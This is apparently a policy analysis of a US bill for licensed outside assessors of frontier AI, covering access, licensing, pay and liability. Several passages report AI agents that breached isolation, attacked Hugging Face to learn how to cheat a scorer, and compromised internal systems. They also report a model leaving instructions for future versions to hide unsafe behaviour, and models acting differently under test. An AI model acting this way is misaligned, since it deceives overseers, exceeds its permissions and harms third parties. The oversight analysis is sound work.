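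Assessors can also run a good test too late. Outside evaluators have often seen only the finished version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses risks from a company's internal use of its models and risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it works as an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face attack supports it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said it never intended to release, so a pre-release test would not have included it.

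### What a model does when it thinks nobody is watching

An assessor can't directly observe how a model behaves when it thinks it is unobserved. Assessors usually run realistic tests instead, but a model that recognizes a test may follow its rules more strictly than it would in ordinary use. According to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*, a Greek article based on the Guardian's coverage, Anthropic reported in 2025 that in about 13% of automated test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown signs of noticing that the conversation wasn't natural. The figure leaves out any cases where the model noticed but gave no sign, so the true share could be higher. Newer models may also differ.

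The assessor wants to know the failure rate in situations that the model classifies as real. The rule of three can't provide this, because three million trials without a failure would bound the rate only in situations that the model classifies as tests.

Assessors can learn from a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task. METR learned from this text that agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. Their actions alone couldn't have shown that they recognized this. But written reasoning may leave out what led to a model's decision, so an assessor who finds no bad intentions in it can't conclude that there were none.

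The timing of an assessment also matters. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Outside assessors who saw only the finished model might have missed this.

For now, claims about unobserved behavior rest mostly on arguments like those in a safety case. Even when each step is reasonable, the conclusion can be much less certain than a finding that a filter was on in March.

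### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

Anthropic has put arguments of this kind in writing and let METR check them. In 2025 it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions by the models that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's assessment. METR also pointed out that checking a developer's argument is a narrower job than building an independent case for or against a model's safety.

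Anthropic again shared an unredacted report and other materials for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

An outside assessor can find gaps in a company's reasoning by reading it carefully, without running any tests. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the danger that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would automate research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used.

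A reviewer who only reads documents can't find evidence that the company never collected. The review's conclusions may also be out of date by the time they are published. METR's May review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. An IVO that reports every six months could have the same problem if the company starts using a stronger model internally before the report is ready.

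METR gathered more of its own evidence in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A reviewer who can run the model can follow up a suspicion that the company hasn't investigated.

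### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can learn a lot when a company cooperates, but that much can still stay out of reach. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August 2026. OpenAI let them study the agents' messages and transcripts and supplied about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis, but METR took no payment.

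The investigators reconstructed much of what had happened. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for ways to cheat. The evidence suggested that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers.

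The first dataset was far from complete. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators described the gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a second set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first. The investigators then tried to trace each of 100 randomly sampled messages to the agent that had written it. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An IVO could use the same method to check whether a company has handed over a full set of records. If it traced all 100 sampled messages, the rule of three would put the missing share below about 3%.

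The additional data was more than anyone could read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyze the transcripts. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and some of their mistakes went unnoticed for a while. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had sometimes misled it on purpose. A company's IVO would face the same difficulty whenever it had to examine months of work by thousands of agents.

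Some questions remained out of reach because of the terms or the available access:

- **The internal model.** The investigators couldn't run the model that most of the agents used. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- **The company's systems.** They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves.
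- **Other incidents.** They didn't examine earlier incidents during training, or the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- **The safeguards.** The agreed questions didn't cover how effective the safeguards were, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work.

The last exclusion matters most for an adequacy assessment. For the test, OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful hacking. METR thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it didn't investigate this. An IVO would need to, because the answer would help show whether the company's usual mitigations are adequate.

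The scope of the METR investigation also left open whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta said the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The investigation can neither confirm nor refute the lawsuit's allegation.

Shortly before this investigation began, METR described what a thorough one would require. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The August investigators interviewed staff and had most of the relevant transcripts.

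METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside assessors after future incidents. It wrote that this had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. A legal duty to admit assessors would reduce this pressure, since a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by refusing to invite them.

### The access the bill would guarantee

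Section 4(c)(1) of the U.S. House bill entitles a compliance auditor to timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. Section 5(e) gives an IVO almost the same right on request. Neither clause specifies who decides what is necessary. An IVO might want to run an unreleased model for a week, while the company might think a summary of its own tests is enough.

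The company may impose security protocols on both kinds of assessor, but it would have more freedom with the compliance auditor. To protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, it could forbid the auditor to take notes, make copies or remove documents, and require the auditor to work only on its premises. For an IVO, the protocols must be "reasonable" and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A ban on notes might be tolerable for an auditor who needs to read one set of board minutes, but it would make an investigation like METR's almost impossible.

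An IVO would have to report any material limit on its scope, access or information. This is one of the bill's most useful provisions, because readers could tell a thorough assessment from one in which the company withheld test results. The compliance auditor has no such duty, so it could fail to mention that the company refused to provide something. If an auditor cited only meeting minutes, the Under Secretary wouldn't know whether the auditor had asked for the system logs. Congress could fix this by applying the IVO's disclosure rule to the compliance audit.

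A right of access is also of little use if the evidence no longer exists. Section 4 requires companies to keep audit reports and the material they redact from publications, but not system logs or old versions of models. If the virus company deleted its filter logs after 30 days, its yearly auditor could see only the last month of them.

The industry's main objection to deep access is the risk to trade secrets. Reuters reports that AI companies worry evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to competitors. The worry is reasonable, since details of how a company trains a model could save a rival months of work. Confidentiality rules would let the company sue an assessor who leaked those details, but a former assessor would still know the training method.

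The bill lets companies control how assessors handle secrets, and such controls can work without stopping the review. During the July pilot, OpenAI escorted the outside researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building, and they still found flaws. The bill would also hold an IVO's subcontractors to the same confidentiality requirements and have the Under Secretary set up a secure way to submit reports.

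These precautions don't resolve cases where the secret is the evidence. An assessor may need to know about a company's training methods to explain why a model cheats, but the company may regard those methods as its most valuable property. For this reason, OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used its internal model from METR's public report. The best compromise may be to let the assessor see such details and keep them out of the published version. This protects the company from competitors, although outside experts can't check that part of the assessor's reasoning.

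### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much of this access without waiting for a law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised them "employee-like access" too. The companies have carried out these promises quite differently.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.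 Other evaluators get less access. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organizations, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined task. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo's six researchers will study whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. They can examine relevant code and data and send questions to versions of a model still in training, which addresses Apollo's complaint about late testing.

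The table compares two of these arrangements with the bill.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | IVO under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Agreed claims, models and time periods | Whatever is reasonably necessary for the assessment |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it can't provide for technical reasons, or withholds to protect security or intellectual property | No listed exceptions, but the company may impose narrow security protocols |
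| Control over findings | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR may question publicly | Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence | The report goes to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time |

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's program fell well short of Altman's promise. Von Arx objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's researchers, the researchers must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of partners in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds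 Good Evaluators* (2026) but concluded that the access did not meet Altman's commitment.

Limiting evaluators to agreed claims gives everyone a definite question to answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organizing the work around a developer's safety claims, which outsiders then try to verify or disprove. But the company can avoid making the claim that matters. The virus company might invite outsiders to check that its chat app blocks 99% of pathogen requests, and they could confirm this without looking at the developers' interface. An IVO could avoid this problem because its task is to assess the mitigations as a whole.

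The embedded programs have so far produced more agreements than findings. The clearest public result is from the July pilot at OpenAI, before the September pledges. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI removed, though they expected more openness in future.

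Employees' willingness to talk may matter as much as the written terms. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its sensitive-information policies. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak. The FRONTIER Act would entitle an assessor to interview staff, but employees who feared for their jobs could answer every question without mentioning a test the assessor hadn't asked about.

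## Who the auditors are, who licenses them and who pays them

Under the FRONTIER Act, private organizations would carry out both checks, and the developer would choose them and usually pay them. An auditor in that position may hesitate to ask about a test the company would rather not discuss. The bill's main safeguard is the federal license, which only IVOs would need and could lose.

### Private regulators in competition

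King, who supports the bill, traces its approach to "regulatory markets", an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed for AI in April 2023. Under their plan, the government sets goals and licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best ways to meet those goals. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules. An IVO would have less power than these regulators, because it could recommend changes but not order them.

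King expects the market to attract former engineers from the big AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. Each IVO would build a track record, and he argues that no developer would want an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that private auditing stops power over AI from concentrating in one institution. Brundage works at AVERI, and some of his co-authors work for organizations that might do the audits, including METR and Apollo.

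But IVOs would compete for business from the companies they review, and a developer might avoid an IVO for being strict as well as for being slow. King answers that the Commerce Department could revoke the license of an IVO that did biased or shoddy work. The argument for private auditors therefore depends heavily on how well the licensing works.

Two California measures that reached their final form in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the market for AI audits. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defense against some injury lawsuits. An early version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll in a state register and let people report their misconduct. The final acts may differ from these drafts. A register of auditors could probably coexist with the July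 version of the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new auditing duties on AI developers but would still let them impose duties on auditors.

### Getting a license

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an applicant's plan must propose methods and explain how the applicant would keep them up to date, prescribe corrective actions and check that the developer carries out those actions. The plan must also describe the qualifications of the people who would do the work.

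The Under Secretary must then find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level of mitigation. Panels of experts on particular risks could give advice.

When each IVO has its own method, a developer can choose an IVO whose tests it expects to pass. Suppose one IVO tests every product that uses a model, and another tests only the most popular one. The virus company would prefer the second, which might never look at its unfiltered interface for software developers. The Under Secretary could prevent this by making tests of all products a minimum requirement for assessments. King also wants Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), partly so it can supply test methods for government and industry to share.

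The Under Secretary may be unable to make the finding about the plan honestly, because even an IVO with excellent methods can't ensure that a model reaches the acceptable level if the developer ignores its advice. Read literally, the clause might prevent the Under Secretary from licensing anyone. A practical official would probably ask only whether the methods are good enough to detect a shortfall. Congress could remove the doubt by replacing "ensure that" with "determine whether".

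### Losing it

The bill names six findings that would oblige the Under Secretary to revoke a license:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fall short of the acceptable level, or did so in the past.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
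- It fails to carry out its duties under section 5.

An IVO can lose its license when models fall short, but not if it can show that it reported the failure and recommended adequate corrective actions. It must also show that the failure occurred because the developer did not carry out those actions, and not because of any defect in the IVO's work.

This gives an IVO a reason to report too many problems. It can lose its license for passing a model that falls short, but none of the six grounds clearly applies if it reports a deficiency that doesn't exist, as long as it followed its plan and believed what it wrote. The exception also covers only remedies that would have worked. If the virus company installs the filter its IVO recommended and attackers still get through, the IVO can't blame the company. The IVO would be safer recommending a filter, identity checks and a slower release together,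 even if the filter alone would probably be enough.

How strong this pull is depends on how often mistakes come to light. Suppose an IVO's license is worth $50 million in future profit, and an adverse report costs it $1 million on average because the client might hire someone else next time. Let p be the probability that a model falls short, and d the probability that someone discovers the shortfall after the IVO has passed the model. An IVO that cares only about money reports a deficiency when

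p × d × $50 million > $1 million

| Chance that someone discovers a wrong pass (d) | The IVO reports a deficiency when p is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 2% or less | Never |

With these invented figures, the same rule leads to over-reporting when mistakes are always discovered and to under-reporting when they rarely are. Under-reporting is probably the bigger danger at first, because catastrophes should be rare and an IVO could defend many wrong passes as reasonable estimates.

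Over-reporting would still make it hard for officials to tell which deficiencies mattered, and companies would spend money on safeguards that added little. The bill discourages this slightly by requiring that the corrective actions in a report be necessary to reach the acceptable level. An IVO that listed unnecessary ones might violate section 5.

The exception also doesn't clearly protect an IVO whose advice the company follows. Suppose the IVO finds a weak filter and recommends a better one, which the company installs within a week. The model was already falling short before the IVO gave its advice, so the shortfall didn't result from the company ignoring that advice. The IVO could argue that it had never "verified" the model, but the bill doesn't define that word. A better exception would protect any IVO that promptly reported a shortfall and recommended a sound remedy.

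Revoking a license could also be too severe a penalty to use. If only two IVOs existed, revoking one's license would leave all the work to the other. In accounting, Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 after the Enron scandal left four very large firms. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors agreed not to try the firm if it met certain conditions, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three. Section 3(c) of the bill calls for provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which may leave room for milder penalties.

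### Who may work for whom

The bill itself bans compliance auditors from having financial ties with the developer or receiving pay that depends on the result. It leaves the details for IVOs to regulations, which must cover conflicts of interest, reports on funding and revenue, and self-audits of staff and leadership. Section 5 doesn't ban paying an IVO according to its findings, so the Under Secretary would have to add that ban.

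Such a ban wouldn't remove all the pressure. As Brundage and colleagues note, an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favorable result. The bill doesn't set a minimum length for an IVO's contract or make a developer explain why it dismissed one. The virus company could therefore replace its IVO after a harsh report. It couldn't suppress the report, because the Under Secretary would receive it at the same time, but the next IVO would know that the company had replaced the last one over a harsh report.

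An IVO must be independent of the whole AI industry, a stricter rule than the usual one that an auditor be independent of its client. This may be hard to satisfy when the industry supplies the IVO's income. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An IVO that worked only for frontier developers and earned the same from each would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, but there are probably only five very large developers. The IVO would need other income or a looser limit, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI.

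Auditors' staff have conflicts of interest too. Many experts hold shares in AI companies, and former employees may be unable to sell theirs quickly if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor hold no direct stake in the company under audit and that everyone else disclose theirs. If long waiting periods for former employees would exclude too many people, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors. The bill would require a compliance auditor to disclose its staff's conflicts but wouldn't forbid them. An IVO's lead assessor would have to certify that the IVO had no conflicts as defined in the regulations.

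### An experiment with polluting factories

Economists have tested what happens when the audited company no longer picks and pays its auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat makes factories with high pollution potential hire private auditors, who measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants in and around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 240 plants stayed in the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes together:

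- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the auditors' visits without warning the auditors which ones.
- In the second year, they paid a bonus for accurate reports.

Auditors under the old system earned about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a full audit cost about 40,000, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Many evidently skipped some tests. In the comparison group, 29% of reports falsely put pollution below the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true share was 59%.

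The new system, which paid 45,000 rupees per audit, made these false reports about 80% less common. Plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction compared with the normal variation between plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so the result wasn't due to better auditors.

More government inspections had less effect than the new audits. In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers roughly doubled official inspections, from two to four per plant each year. Duflo and colleagues found no significant fall in pollution in their preliminary analysis, and suggested that an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. The plants that cut their pollution under the new audits were the dirtiest ones, and J-PAL, a research network based at MIT, explains that the regulator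 reserves its harshest penalties for them. By the same logic, honest IVO reports might change little if developers expected no consequences.

Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its audit system in 2015, as J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports. It also adopted predetermined fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

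Rechecking an AI assessment would be harder than rechecking a chimney in Gujarat, where engineers could repeat the measurement with the same equipment and compare the two numbers. Two IVOs could honestly disagree about a model's risk, so rechecks would work better for facts such as how many pathogen requests a filter blocks. Congress also couldn't copy one part of the new system and count on the same effect, because the researchers changed all the parts at once and can't tell how much each one mattered.

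### What inspectors find in financial audits

American public companies still pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. After Enron, Congress tried to limit that conflict with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the act, the board's audit committee, not management, hires the auditor, the lead partner must change every five years, and the auditor can't sell the client many kinds of consulting. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors' work.

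PCAOB inspectors still find many weak audits. In 2024, they found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in about 39% of the audits they reviewed across all firms, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest US firms, the share fell from 26% to 20%. The PCAOB picks many audits because they are riskier, so the rates across all audits are probably lower. A deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

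Even so, experienced firms working with detailed accounting standards failed one in five of these inspections more than 20 years after the reform. IVOs would have less experience and no settled standards, so a higher failure rate wouldn't be surprising. The public knows about the weak financial audits only because inspectors recheck them.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards, and many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Under Secretary oversee auditors.

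| Feature | Gujarat experiment | US financial auditing | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The board's audit committee | The developer |
| Who pays | A central pool | The audited company | Probably the developer |
| Whether pay may depend on the findings | Only through a bonus for accuracy | No | No for compliance auditors, left to regulation for IVOs |
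| Who rechecks the work | Independent engineers, at random | PCAOB inspectors | The Under Secretary may order rechecks of IVO findings, but not of compliance audits |
| Whether the lead auditor must change | No rule | Every five years | No rule |

The Under Secretary could supply some of what the bill lacks by ordering random rechecks of IVOs' findings. This should be possible because the power to order ad hoc assessments includes assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. If five companies each had two reports a year, rechecking 20% of the ten reports would take two extra assessments. Rechecks would make a wrong pass more likely to be discovered, which would give IVOs more reason to report real problems.

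The power to set conflict-of-interest rules might also allow a central fund for IVO fees, but probably not random assignment, because section 5(b) has each developer "retain" its own IVO. Brundage and colleagues discuss other ways to pay auditors, including an industry levy and payment by insurers, who would want accurate estimates of risk. They don't recommend one because so little evidence exists on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

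### Protection from lawsuits

Section 5(q) would protect an IVO from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The IVO would only need to have held a license at the time of the assessment. Even victims who could prove that the IVO had been careless would have no claim against it.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that an IVO caused through willful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects vaccine makers during public health emergencies. That law requires an intentional act for a wrongful purpose, without justification and despite an obvious and very large risk. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, which is more than most civil cases require. They also couldn't demand internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask a judge to dismiss the case. An IVO that had acted consistently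 with its legal duties and official guidance would win automatically.

People who lost property but suffered no injury couldn't sue the IVO. If an IVO knowingly hid a flaw in a model's safeguards and the model destroyed $3 billion of equipment at power stations, the owners could recover nothing from the IVO. The IVO would lose its license, and prosecutors might charge it with lying to the government, but the bill's fines for violating section 5 apply only to developers.

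The argument for immunity rests on the size of the possible claims. An IVO might earn $5 million from an assessment and face claims for billions if the assessment proved wrong. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors in this position might refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an outside check is most valuable. Liability would also deter less than the size of the claims implies, because an uninsured IVO with $20 million in assets can lose no more than $20 million, whether the damages are $1 billion or $100 billion.

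In the same paper, however, Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrower protection that would shield auditors only if they followed established best practices. They also warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. The bill mostly avoids that gap because it doesn't shield developers, but it gives a careless licensed IVO the same protection as a careful one. That leaves fear of losing the license to keep IVOs careful, and that fear is weak if mistakes rarely come to light.

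Congress could make immunity depend on whether the IVO followed its approved plan, and cap the damages when it didn't, for example at ten times its fee. An IVO could more easily buy insurance if its maximum liability were known.

The immunity is also limited to losses connected with a catastrophe that actually happens. If an honest IVO reported a deficiency and the company's share price fell, the company could still sue. Brundage and colleagues give a similar example. An IVO that carelessly passed a dangerous model would therefore be safer from lawsuits than one that wrongly criticized a safe model, which would offset some of the incentive to over-report. Compliance auditors would have no immunity from either kind of lawsuit.

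### How much assurance, and from whom

The number of auditors needed depends on how certain their conclusions have to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit. The researchers describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical audit | What it could still miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
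|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months on one system, relying heavily on what the company says | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Several months of direct tests and interviews, covering company practices too | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
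| AAL-3 | Several years of monitoring, with full access to all models | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several teams, designed to catch deliberate deception | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the virus company, an AAL-1 auditor could test the filter on the chat app but might rely on the company's statements about its other products. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to test the interface for software developers and compare the logs with what staff said. If the company had secretly kept a second, unfiltered version of the model, an auditor would probably need AAL-3 access to find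 it.

An IVO would probably fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3. It would have broad access and work continuously, but AAL-3 also requires the auditor's pay to come from someone other than the company. The bill would require an IVO to describe its methods and any limits on its work, but not its confidence in the result. A reader might therefore give equal weight to a pass based on a small sample and one based on a year of close monitoring. The Under Secretary may add to the required contents of these reports, and could require each one to include its assurance level.

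Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. An assessment costing $5 million a year would add about 0.15% to the AI spending of a company that barely met the bill's threshold of $10 billion over three years.

Specialists are scarcer. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the dedicated organizations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but a foreign government agency is unlikely to serve as an IVO. If Apollo were still that size, the six researchers it has assigned to OpenAI would make up at least 30% of its staff, and OpenAI is one of the five companies that would probably need an IVO.

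Accounting firms, law firms and companies that test computer security could also apply. The big accounting firms have plenty of staff but may struggle to show they are independent of the AI industry. EY, for instance, audits the accounts of Alphabet and Meta. The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, as long as they follow the same rules and the IVO remains responsible for the whole. An accounting firm with few AI clients could therefore lead an assessment in the way Homewood and colleagues suggest for compliance reviews. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income.

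### If no one gets a license

Very large developers must hire an IVO within a set time after the first license is granted. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting that license. If nobody qualified, or an Under Secretary who disliked the system approved nobody, the duty would never take effect, and these developers would need only their yearly compliance audits. The July bill's limits on state auditing laws would apply even before the first license was granted, so states couldn't fill the gap by imposing their own adequacy assessments on developers.

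The duty could also begin before there are enough IVOs. A single licensed IVO with room for one client would start the one-year countdown for all five companies. A year later, four of them might have nobody to hire and face penalties of up to $1 million a day. A court might well refuse to fine a company that had no IVO to hire. But the only licensed IVO could charge almost any price, and would be under pressure to take on more clients than it could properly assess.

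Congress could avoid both problems by starting the duty once there are enough licensed IVOs for every very large developer, and by having CAISI do the assessments if there still aren't enough by a fixed date. CAISI would need more staff, and the companies would probably object to giving a government office that much access.

As written, the bill relies on yearly reports from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress. The reports would cover the number of IVOs, their capacity and independence, and any barriers to entry. Congress would learn of a shortage, but the shortage would not automatically trigger any action under the bill.

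Too little funding for licensing could make a shortage of IVOs more likely. According to King, the June draft authorized $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029 for CAISI, which was to do the licensing. The July bill has no such funding for the Under Secretary, and its fees on developers would cover only the cost of registering them. Without enough experts to judge the applications, the Under Secretary might have to license IVOs with little scrutiny or leave applicants waiting.

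## What happens when an auditor finds a deficiency

An IVO that finds a developer's mitigations inadequate would start a 30-day exchange of documents, and the developer could keep selling the model throughout.

### Thirty days of documents

Suppose the virus company has grown large enough to need an IVO. In its report, delivered on 1 March, the IVO finds that mitigation is below the acceptable level because the interface for software developers has no pathogen filter, and it recommends installing one. Section 5 of the U.S. House bill sets the deadline for each step.

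| Latest date | Document | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO's report, with the deficiency and the recommended corrective action | The company and the Under Secretary |
| 15 March | The company's description of what it has done or intends to do | The IVO |
| 22 March | The IVO's signed opinion on whether that is enough | The company |
| 31 March | The company's post-assessment report, with a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion | The Under Secretary |
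| 31 March | A high-level summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report | The public |
| 1 September | The next regular report | The company and the Under Secretary |

The company replies that it will install the filter for new customers in June but exempt existing ones, because the filter would slow down their products. The IVO calls this inadequate. The bill doesn't provide for a second round of responses, so the company doesn't have to improve its offer, and the September report may repeat the finding.

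The post-assessment report must include the IVO's opinion of the company's plan, but need not include the plan. The penalty for misrepresentation covers only statements in that report. If the company told the IVO it would install a filter in June but never meant to, its lawyers could argue that the false promise was in a document the penalty doesn't cover. The government could reply that a false plan doesn't meet the bill's requirement for a description. The Under Secretary could avoid the dispute by requiring the post-assessment report to include the plan, with a date for each step.

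### Reports between the regular ones

An IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days if it learns that a company it passed no longer meets the standard, that the fixes the IVO recommended would no longer be enough, or that something in the company's post-assessment report is no longer accurate. The company then has seven days to reply, and the IVO has another seven to judge the reply. The Under Secretary must have the company's reply and the IVO's opinion by the 21st day.

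The public would not see any of this, because the duty to publish covers only regular reports. If the IVO passed the virus company in March and withdrew its approval in April, the favorable report could remain the latest one on the company's website until 1 October.

The Under Secretary could also order an ad hoc assessment at any time, for instance to check whether a company had carried out its corrective actions. An assessment in July would show that the virus company had missed its June date, but the only direct result would be another report.

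Even these shorter deadlines are long compared with the time between releases in 2026. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6, according to ARI. By 3 September, the company was releasing GPT-6 Astra. An IVO reporting every six months could have missed one of these models entirely before its release.

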